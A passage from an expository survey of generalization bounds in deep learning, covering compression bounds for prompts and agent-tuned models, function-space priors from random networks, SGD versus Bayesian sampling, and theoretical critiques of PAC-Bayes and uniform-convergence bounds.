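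It succeeded for 38 of 41 models, where success meant a validation score at most 5 percent worse in relative terms. Agents that received no summary did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt. For one language model with about 30 nonstandard design choices, 16 tokens were enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8.

A 32-token message gives a bound on the reproduced model, but the bound is loose if the prior treats all messages as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the message takes about 530 bits. The penalty is about 20 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. Using a language model as the prior would shorten the code, as it did for CLIP's prompts, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to construct such a prior for this kind of shorthand.

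Limiting what the first agent could learn from the validation set gave much tighter bounds. After each experiment, the agent found out only whether the new model was better than the best so far. With at most 50 experiments and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers leading to the seventh improvement. The final model depends on the validation set only through this sequence, so it can be encoded in about 24 bits.

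On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation images, the final model had a validation error of 6.1 percent, and the bound on its true error rate was 8.6 percent. Across the five classification tasks, the error rate on a separate holdout set differed from the validation error by at most 1.9 percentage points. On all eight tasks, the agents did at least as well on holdout data as agents that saw exact scores.

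To try to make the explanation fail, Bertran and colleagues then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. Of 102 models, 38 overfitted, with validation scores more than 10 percent better than their holdout scores. None of these gains could be reproduced from a 128-token summary. Failure to reproduce flagged all 38 overfitted models, but also 6 of the 64 that had not overfitted.

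As with CLIP, the guarantee requires that the pretrained model wasn't trained on the validation data. Claude may have been trained on some of these public data sets. The agents improved gradually, which suggests that they weren't relying on memorized answers, but Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that data collected after Claude's training would be a better test.

### What the pretrained model contributes

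Short codes are most useful when people choose a model, prompt or method after looking at the data used to evaluate it, because a code-length bound is still valid in that case and a plain held-out bound is not. The code-length bound also explains why prompt writers and research agents rarely overfit, since there are few short prompts and methods to choose from compared with the number of examples.

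None of this explains why a good prompt exists. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that a good bound needs a prior with enough weight on good models, and here pretraining supplies that weight. Akinwande and colleagues concede that their analysis cannot address how CLIP itself came to generalize. For CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues needed about 10,000 bits to describe a network trained from scratch that got about a third of its training images wrong. With CLIP, about 1,600 bits are enough for an error of 2.3 percent, even if every token is given the same number of bits. The difference measures how much information about the task CLIP already contained, but the bound does not count the bits needed to describe CLIP's own weights. CLIP has several hundred million weights, and counting even one bit for each would make any bound based on 50,000 images vacuous.

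One could instead count the complexity of those weights against the much larger data set on which CLIP was trained. This would bound how well CLIP matches images with captions from the same source, but not how well it sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The bounds for pretrained language models have the same limitation, since they cover next-token prediction on the training source and not detecting hate speech. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that pretraining works because most images and language share a common set of learnable features, but their bounds neither depend on this assumption about the world nor test it.

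## The chance that random weights fit the data

The architecture of a network trained from scratch may favor some functions over others before training starts. To measure this bias, one can draw all the weights at random, as in initialization, and record which function the network computes. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that random weights produce the function f.

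The bounds so far used priors over weights or codes for weights. A prior over functions instead adds up the probability of all weight settings that compute the same function. The bound then depends on P(S), the probability that a network with random weights labels every example in the training set S correctly, which is the marginal likelihood of the training labels. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses P(S) to bound the error on new data of networks that make no training errors.

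### The share of random networks that fit

A function is bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad function correctly labels all n independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Averaged over possible training sets, the total prior probability of the bad functions that fit is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n. By Markov's inequality, this total is at most (1 − ε)^n/δ for a random training set, with probability at least 1 − δ.

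Now draw random networks until one gets every training example right. This amounts to drawing a function from the Bayesian posterior, which here is the prior restricted to functions that fit. The chance that the function is bad is the bad functions' share of P(S), which is at most (1 − ε)^n / (δ·P(S)). Setting this equal to a small number γ and solving for ε gives

−ln(1 − ε) = ( ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ ) / n

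For small error rates, −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε, so the error is at most roughly ln(1/P(S))/n. Because ε depends on the sample through P(S), a full proof has to cover many values of ε at once. To do this, the theorem in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, by Valle-Pérez and Louis, adds ln n to the numerator. Its denominator is n − 1, and its bound holds for all but a fraction γ of the posterior.

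The 2018 version bounds the average error over the posterior instead. This bound follows from the Langford–Seeger inequality, because the KL divergence of the restricted prior from the full one is ln(1/P(S)). Valle-Pérez and Louis also proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them.

With two classes, the bound is informative only if a random network is more likely than n coin flips to produce all n true labels. The coin flips succeed with probability 2^(−n).

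### Estimating a probability of 10^−800

For 10,000 MNIST images, P(S) can be as small as 10^−800, which is far too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used the fact that an infinitely wide random network is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each output is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. If that layer is wide and the weights are random and independent, the sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

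The architecture affects the calculation only through the covariance matrix. Each entry measures how similar a random network's outputs tend to be for two images. For fully connected ReLU networks, a formula gives the covariance. For more complicated architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis initialized the network many times and measured the covariance of its outputs.

In a two-class problem, the predicted label is the sign of the output, so P(S) is the probability that all n Gaussian outputs have the right sign. There is no formula for this probability when there are thousands of correlated outputs. The researchers approximated it with expectation propagation, which replaces the condition on each sign with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors until they are mutually consistent.

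They could check the method only on smaller problems. For 10 MNIST images, they drew 10 million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units, and the frequencies of the different labelings closely matched those predicted by the Gaussian process. For 1,000 images, expectation propagation and a cruder approximation gave values of ln P(S) within about 10 percent of each other. But expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities in small tests, which would make the bounds too low. The published numbers are therefore estimates of the bounds, although the theorem itself is rigorous.

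### Random networks with seven inputs

For very small problems, one can study the prior by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues used networks with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no function twice.

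A few functions appeared repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89·r), so the most common one appeared in about 1 percent of draws. If the same curve holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference.

The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces a compressor needs to build up a string. They got similar results when they used the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. They also drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network and looked at how it labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. More probable labelings again tended to be simpler, in the sense that fewer images lay close to a boundary between the two classes.

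Part of this follows from a general argument. Any prior can serve as a code, so if the architecture and the distribution of the weights have short descriptions, a function with high probability must have one too. Formally, P(f) is at most 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor. But this is only an upper limit, and a prior that treats all functions alike also satisfies it. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) make this point explicitly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* The argument shows that any strong bias in a network's prior must be toward simple functions, but the evidence that such a bias exists is experimental.

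### Bounds for image classifiers

Valle Pérez and colleagues then computed bounds for 10,000 training images from each of three data sets, after merging each set's ten classes into two groups of five. The last column is inferred from the bounds.

| Data | Network | Test error | Bound | Chance that random weights fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% | 10^−620 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% | 10^−800 |
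| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% | 10^−830 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% | 10^−900 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% | 10^−2,880 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% | 10^−3,160 |

Coin flips would fit 10,000 labels with probability 10^−3,010. Random networks fit the true MNIST labels far more often, but still almost never. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network does only slightly better than coin flips, and the bound for the fully connected network is vacuous.

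The MNIST bounds are about as good as Dziugaite and Roy's best, which was 16.1 percent for the same two groups of digits, and they use less than a fifth as many images. However, Dziugaite and Roy's bound was a true guarantee for a network they had built, while the newer bounds are estimates for a network drawn from the Bayesian posterior. As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomized more of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bounds rose along with the test error.

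Valle-Pérez and Louis extended the tests to 19 architectures, including standard designs such as ResNet-50, on five image data sets with a range of training set sizes. Test error usually falls as a power of the training set size, n^(−α), where α depends mainly on the data. The bounds fell in roughly the same way, and their exponents correlated well with those measured for test error, although the exact values differed.

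The match has a mathematical explanation. If the training examples arrive one at a time, P(S) is the product of the probabilities that the posterior based on the earlier examples predicts each next label correctly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the error rates at every sample size up to n. Dividing by n gives the average error over those sample sizes. The sum is the area under the learning curve, which also determines the length of a prequential code.

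If the error falls as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, its average over sample sizes up to n falls with the same exponent but is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α), or 2 for α = 0.5. The bound is therefore necessarily somewhat loose, because it includes mistakes made when the posterior had little data. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that under these conditions the bound is within a constant factor of the true error for large samples.

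The bounds also ranked architectures fairly well. For convolutional networks trained on 1,000 handwritten Japanese characters, the bound correctly predicted that average pooling (averaging neighboring signals) would give the lowest error, then max pooling, then no pooling. Among the larger standard architectures, networks with lower bounds tended to have lower test errors, but the differences were small. Zhang and Louis later found that the bound tracks the difficulty of the data better than several measures computed from trained weights.

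### A million training runs

The theorem covers networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior, as if by drawing random weights until they fit the data. In practice, networks are usually trained with SGD. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD finds each function about as often as random drawing would, and Mingard and colleagues tested this assumption directly.

They used 10,000 MNIST training images, labeled odd or even, and 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to all the test images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions fit the training data. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times from different random weights, stopping each run when it first reached zero training error. They counted how often each function appeared, then drew a million functions from the Gaussian process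 posterior for the same training set.

The two methods agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian draws. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the total for each method, and the two methods typically gave these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, and for a recurrent network on film reviews.

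The 913 functions don't count as 913 separate confirmations, though, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images therefore predicts a function's probability, and much of the agreement arises because both methods tend to fail on the same few difficult digits. The agreement still supports the Bayesian account, but it is less surprising than a match across 10^30 possibilities might seem.

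The match was much worse with noisy labels. After randomizing 20 percent of the training labels, Mingard and colleagues measured an average test error of 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3 percent of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. They attribute this to noise making the posterior less concentrated, so that other influences on training matter more.

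Even with clean labels and the same prior and data, increasing the batch size from 32 images to 512 with the Adam optimizer raised the average error from 1.13 percent to 2.67 percent. Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior explains why networks with so many weights generalize at all, when most functions that fit the training set are wrong on about half of new images. They argue that the optimizer matters for a separate question, which is how to improve a network that already generalizes.

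### Weakening the bias toward simplicity

A correlation between simplicity and good generalization doesn't show that one causes the other. ReLU networks are hard to use for testing this, because their prior hardly changes with the spread of the random weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. When the weights of a tanh network have a large spread, each layer amplifies small changes in the input, and random networks compute more complicated functions. The final version appeared in 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

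The main experiments again used functions of seven binary inputs, now with ten-layer networks. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors on them, and the other 64 served as the test set. On simple target functions, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well, while those with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse. Both kinds did badly on complex targets, and a learner that picked at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance on any target.

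The second kind of network was still strongly biased toward simple functions, the simplest being about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a prior has to halve the probability of each function per bit to keep the complex ones from dominating as a group. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior does almost exactly that, and each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Which levels become more probable after training then depends on the data.

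Mingard, Rees and colleagues also tested the effect of discarding every solution above a complexity limit. As they raised the limit beyond the complexity of the target, the random learner's error grew steadily, but the strongly biased network's error hardly changed because that network rarely found overly complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

To test whether the prior could predict the results of training, they multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit a random training set. This prediction closely matched the distribution of functions that a variant of SGD found, for both kinds of network and for several targets and sample sizes. Networks with a wider spread of initial weights also generalized worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those problems were too large to compute the prediction.

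### Networks found by guessing

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with random weights by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that classified every training image correctly, a method they called "guess and check". These networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization comes mainly from the architecture, and that good solutions take up more of the space of weights than bad ones.

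Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. A network with large weights gives extreme outputs, so its loss is already tiny when it first classifies all the training images correctly. The gradients are then tiny too, and training practically stops while some images are barely on the correct side of the decision boundary.

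Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing. With the large initial weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 percent and guessing reached 82.8 percent. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent, but guessing didn't improve, because scaling all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive factor doesn't change the predicted labels. The functions SGD finds must therefore occupy only a small part of the region where networks fit the training data.

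Guessing between two digits gives an error rate of about 50 percent. Random networks that fit 16 images have an error rate of about 17 percent, and this improvement is roughly the contribution of the architecture and the data together. SGD lowers the rate further to about 4 percent. In this case it removes more than three quarters of the remaining errors, a large effect for a factor described as secondary, although the prior explains why the networks generalize at all.

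Networks trained with SGD generalized better as they got wider, while random networks stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth worsened generalization by similar amounts in both kinds of network, which suggests that the architecture causes this effect rather than SGD.

Two differences may explain why Mingard and colleagues found no such advantage for SGD. They used 10,000 training images instead of 16, which leaves much less room for SGD and Bayesian sampling to differ. Their Bayesian sampler was also more demanding. Guess and check accepts any network with the right signs, however narrow the margin, while the Gaussian process in their main comparison treated the labels as target values of +1 and −1, which favors functions that fit with some margin. Nobody can settle the matter by running guess and check on 10,000 images, because the chance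 of success shrinks exponentially with the number of images.

Peleg and Hein's result also makes the experiments with tanh networks harder to interpret. Changing the spread of the initial weights changes both the prior and how SGD behaves. For functions of seven inputs, the Bayesian prediction matched the trained networks at both settings, so the prior is probably the main cause of the difference between them. There is no such prediction for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so poorer optimization could account for some of the difference there.

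### Infinite width and fixed features

A Gaussian process describes the limit of infinite width, so the estimated bound can't reflect the benefits of width that Peleg and Hein found. The bound also leaves out feature learning. In the Gaussian process, the architecture fixes, before training starts, how similar any two images are. Real networks adjust their hidden layers during training, so images of the same object may come to produce similar signals even if their pixels have little in common. Zhang and Louis note that feature learning can strongly affect how fast error falls with sample size on some data sets.

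The published bounds all apply to two classes, so the 13.4 percent for MNIST isn't directly comparable to Lotfi and colleagues' 11.6 percent for all ten digits. The method also requires zero training error, which rules out language models that can't predict every token of their training text. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the sample size, and Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples. Researchers also dispute whether the marginal likelihood is a good guide to generalization, and *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* argues that the connection is limited.

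P(S) depends on the architecture and the training data but not on which solution the optimizer found. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* points out that P(S) and the bound can therefore stay the same while the test error rises. Researchers can cause this by adding an "attack set" of mislabeled images to training, which steers the optimizer to a bad solution that still fits the original training set S. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers nearly all the functions in the posterior, and researchers use the attack set to find one of the exceptions.

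## Whether a tight bound explains generalization

A held-out test set usually gives a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes or compression bound, with less work. The main reason to compute such a bound is therefore to learn why a network generalizes. Critics have proved limits on what whole families of bounds can do and tested whether computed bounds change when generalization does.

### A linear classifier that fits its noise

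Uniform convergence bounds limit the gap between population and empirical risk for all the models in a class at once. After Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels, researchers tried to tighten these bounds by shrinking the class to the models that SGD finds. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) gave an example where even the smallest possible class does not give a tight bound.

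Each input in the example has two parts. The first part, x₁, carries the label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It equals 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The second part, x₂, is noise, made up of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Its weights start at zero, and one step of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

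w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = Σ yᵢ·x₂ᵢ

So w₁ points in the right direction, while w₂ is a sum of noise vectors. On a new input, the signal contributes exactly 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32·√(n/D), because the new noise is independent of the noise in the training set. With 1,000 examples and a million noise dimensions, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on roughly one new input in 26,000.

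On a training example, the noise contributes much more, because w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 32. The output is about 4y + 32y, so the classifier makes no training errors. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the output to about 4y − 32y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, this altered dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original.

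A uniform convergence bound can exclude a fraction δ of datasets as misleading, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that if δ is at most 1/4, the remaining datasets always include some dataset and its altered version. The classifier trained on the original has a population risk near 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the altered version, so the bound on the gap must be close to 1. This is true even though every classifier in the class generalizes well, and even if the bound can take a different value for each classifier, as a compression bound does.

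In this example, the classifier does worse on the altered dataset than on new data, so the gap is in the harmless direction. The theorem therefore covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated as one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter report that they too are nearly vacuous here.

They found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

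Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a simple decision boundary with many tiny fluctuations near the training data. On this view, bounds for compressed or noisy networks succeed because compression and noise remove the fluctuations. In the linear example, setting w₂ to zero gives an accurate classifier with few parameters and a nonvacuous bound, but uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier.

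The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues, for example, can extend a compressed model's guarantee to the original model by comparing the two on new unlabeled inputs. Here the two classifiers would disagree on only one input in 26,000, so the guarantee would carry over almost unchanged.

### Forgetting part of the training data

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a substitute for the trained model. For any surrogate Q,

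R(h) − r(h) = [ R(h) − R(Q) ] + [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + [ r(Q) − r(h) ]

and only the middle bracket, the surrogate's own generalization gap, needs uniform convergence. A good surrogate fits the training set slightly worse than h does but depends less on its details.

Their main example is based on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are 1. The trained classifier mislabels a string only if the string is not in the training set but its opposite (the string with every bit flipped) is. It makes no training errors and almost none on new strings, because the training set contains a tiny fraction of all possible strings. But it is almost always wrong on the opposites of the training strings, so uniform convergence fails as before.

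The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and fills them in at random for each prediction. On average, this leaves the error on new strings unchanged and the training error tiny, but reduces the error on the opposites to about 2^(−k). With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, Negrea and colleagues' formula gives an expected gap of at most 1.4 percentage points for k = 20 and about 0.001 points for k = 30.

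They also analyze linear regression with more features than examples. The surrogate in this case is the predictor that training on the same inputs with noiseless labels would have produced. Uniform convergence applies to this surrogate under certain conditions, but the effect of the noise requires a separate argument, which they took from earlier work on linear regression.

The method is circular at both extremes. A surrogate that retains all of h's dependence on the training set is h itself. If the surrogate does not depend on the training set at all, it has no generalization gap, but bounding the difference between its training error and that of h is then the entire original problem.

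A compressed network is also a surrogate for the ordinary one. In Lotfi and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 bound, the compressed network's generalization gap is at most 26 percentage points, and its training error is about 32 points higher than that of an ordinary network that fits every training image. The bound does not limit the difference in population risk between the two networks, so it does not explain why the ordinary network does so much better on new images.

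### A threshold on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds have a limitation even for one of the simplest learning problems. A threshold classifier on the whole numbers from 1 to N labels every number up to some point −1 and every larger number +1. However large N is, fewer than 50 examples are enough to learn such a classifier with 99 percent confidence that its error rate is under 25 percent.

Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot establish that one-dimensional linear classifiers can be learned from few examples. For any learning algorithm, sample size and value chosen in advance, they construct a data distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the error rate exceeds 25 percent or the KL divergence between posterior and prior exceeds the chosen value. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of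 the distribution.

The idea is easiest to see for an algorithm that uses only the order of the examples, not their exact values. Its predictions have to switch from −1 to +1 at one of the examples. That example could be at any of a huge number of positions, so no single prior can give all of them substantial probability. For other algorithms, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. It shows that if N is large enough, every algorithm behaves approximately like an order-only algorithm on some subset of the numbers.

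N must be extremely large to count as "large enough." The theorem implies that a useful PAC-Bayes bound needs a sample size that grows at least in proportion to log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to get down to 1. For N = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, log* N is only 5. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result.

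The data distribution also has to be chosen after the algorithm. If the distribution of inputs is known in advance, one can fix a short list of thresholds spread evenly over it, give each the same prior probability, and learn by picking the best one. This form of quantization keeps the divergence small for any N.

The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) raised the concern that some PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter than the one in Livni and Moran's theorem. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's form can fail too. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) treats their result as a deficiency of standard PAC-Bayes bounds and develops versions that can handle general classes with finite VC dimension.

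Bounds that have already been computed remain valid, and if the divergence on a particular dataset is small, the guarantee holds. But the theorem shows that a vacuous PAC-Bayes bound is weak evidence that a model generalizes poorly, because a model can generalize well even when every prior gives a large divergence.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no bound can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every data source when the class of models is rich enough relative to the sample.

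Suppose a source draws images at random from a fixed collection, and a network can produce any labeling of that collection. The training set contains half of the images, and training returns a model h that fits all of them. In one case, the algorithm always returns h, whatever the data, and h happens to be the correct labeling, so its error rate is 0. In another, the algorithm picked h arbitrarily from all the labelings that fit the training set, so h is wrong on about half of the other images and its error rate is about 25 percent. Someone who sees only h and the training set can't tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the error rate must be off by at least 12.5 points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect about half of all combinations of algorithm and source in this setting.

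Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. An algorithm that favors some set of functions does well when the true function is in that set. If the true function is outside the set, a small sample may still fit a function inside it, in which case the algorithm does badly and the data give no sign of it. Gastpar and colleagues worked out an example with 11 classes and functions that are linear formulas in modular arithmetic. For algorithms with this kind of bias, any estimate of the error rate is off by about 45 percentage points with a probability of more than 40 percent, averaged over the possible sources.

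The paper's theorem for bounds that ignore the algorithm does not show that any specific bound is loose for a specific algorithm and data source. The paper recommends that anyone who proposes a bound state the data sources or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. Its theorems do not cover held-out test sets, since these use data that training did not.

Compression bounds are valid for every source but loose whenever the model has no short code. If h is a correct labeling without any pattern, its code is as long as the list of labels, so the bound is vacuous even though the error rate is 0. Compression bounds can therefore be tight only for sources with short rules. A nonvacuous bound on CIFAR-10 is evidence that CIFAR-10 is such a source, which we could not have learned from a theorem.

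### Stress tests

Even if no bound is tight everywhere, a bound might still track generalization across the networks and datasets people use. Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen bounds in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), and according to Gastpar and colleagues, none was tight in every case. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues published another large comparison, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, in 2020. Zhang and Louis cite both studies as evidence that no single measure explains generalization under every change to training. They add that such comparisons often checked only whether a measure and the test error moved in the same direction.

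Nagarajan and Kolter found that some bounds grow with the training set size n even as test error falls. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, one example per step, until the networks classified 99 percent of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), but bounds based on the size of the weights grew as n^0.68 or faster. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce test error by almost two thirds but make the bounds nearly five times as large, or larger. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

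Zhang and Louis built a more systematic audit around the same concern. A small change in training that hardly affects the test error shouldn't greatly change a measure of generalization, and harder data should change it. Their main example of failure is the path norm, which measures the size of the products of weights along all paths through a network. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 FashionMNIST images and varied only the optimizer or the learning rate:

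| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10^5 | falls fairly steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 10^−1 | changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10^5 to 10^6 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

When Zhang and Louis corrupted increasing fractions of the labels, changing Adam's learning rate reversed the direction in which the path norm moved but barely affected the test error. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training images, falling slowly with SGD and rising about a hundredfold with Adam at the higher learning rate.

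Linear regression suggests why the same measure can follow different curves under different optimizers, which differ in the solutions they favor. If training finds the solution that minimizes one norm of the weights, a different norm of that solution may change steadily with the sample size or level off, depending on which norm training minimized.

Zhang and Louis also proved that if a network's normalization layers cancel the overall scale of its weights, training with a constant learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. The weights can grow enormously in the second case, and any measure based on their size grows with them. This extends the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues from finished networks to whole training runs.

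A PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centered on zero weights did better in that switching from Adam to SGD changed it only slightly. But for a given optimizer, it took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differed widely and fell at different rates as the training sets grew.

The function-space bound, based on the probability that random weights fit the data, passed these tests. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty, reproduced the differences in how fast error falls with sample size, and rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels. These results are for two-class versions of the datasets.

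Part of this success is automatic, because the function-space bound isn't computed from the trained network and can't be affected by changing the optimizer. The number of parameters is equally stable in the audit, yet it predicts generalization poorly. Only the tests on data difficulty are informative here, and they favor the function-space bound.

Some researchers would consider the function-space bound's stability a defect, because the choice of optimizer can change how well a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when training changes the learned function. They object only when it responds to changes that leave the predictions and test error essentially the same. The function-space bound is incomplete by that standard, because in Mingard and colleagues' experiments with Adam, a larger batch size more than doubled the test error while the probability that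 random weights fit the data stayed the same.

### A code length that stays flat

Zhang and Louis also examined Lotfi and colleagues' compression bounds for image classifiers. The compressed network's training error was large, and it rose toward the test error as the training set grew. The KL term, here essentially the code length, hardly changed with training set size on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because the training error is large, and that its complexity term does not reflect how difficult the learning problem is.

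The code length is flat largely because of the setup. The compressed network has a fixed number of coordinates, each rounded to one of a few levels. If the number of coordinates and the number of levels stay the same, the code length can vary only with how often each level occurs, which makes little difference. A code of fixed length can reproduce a few hundred labels almost perfectly but not 50,000, so the training error has to rise as the sample grows.

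Lotfi and colleagues instead chose the number of coordinates separately for each dataset, and their codes were generally longer for harder data. A fairer test of the complexity term would repeat that search at every sample size.

The objection about training error is stronger, since that error makes up more than half of the CIFAR-10 bound. Zhang and Louis argue that such a bound measures how well the compression method works rather than how the original network generalizes. The bound does establish that a network described in 1.2 KB classifies at least 41.8 percent of new images correctly, but it does not explain why a network with a far longer description also gets most of the rest right.

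### What the prior has to contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues take aim at the PAC-Bayes theorem itself. For most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, they prove that the lowest value any posterior can reach depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. In other words, it depends on what share of the models drawn from the prior has each level of training error. Catoni's bound shows why. Its minimum over all posteriors is

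−(1/λ)·ln( average of e^(−λr(h)) under P ) + λ/8n + (ln 1/δ)/λ

and the model h appears in this formula only through its training error r(h).

Suppose there are 500 training examples, λ is 100, and the prior gives equal probability to a model with no training errors and a model that is wrong half the time. The bound is 6.2 percent. If the prior instead puts all its probability on a model with a training error of 10 percent, the bound is 15.5 percent. The first prior gives a lower bound, despite its average training error of 25 percent, because the bound depends more on having a fair chance of drawing a model with very low training error than on the average.

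The result also explains why the KL divergence doesn't have to grow with the number of weights. For the best posterior, it equals the divergence between the distributions of a single number, the training error, under the posterior and under the prior. A larger network increases the divergence only if models with low training error are rarer under its prior.

Suppose we replace the true labels with random ones. If the training errors of models drawn from the prior have the same distribution as before, the best bound is also the same. A bound can therefore be low on true labels only if the prior favors models that fit them over models that fit random labels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that the prior is more than a technical device, and that a good bound presupposes much of what it is meant to explain.

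Catoni's bound can guarantee an error rate of 1.5 percent from 60,000 MNIST images only if the prior gives a probability of at least 5.3 × 10^−12 to models with a training error below about 1.65 percent. A prior that somehow sorted the images perfectly into ten groups and then assigned the ten digits to the groups at random would find a good model with a probability of 2.8 × 10^−7, which is enough. With 20 groups, the probability would be 1.9 × 10^−20, which is too low.

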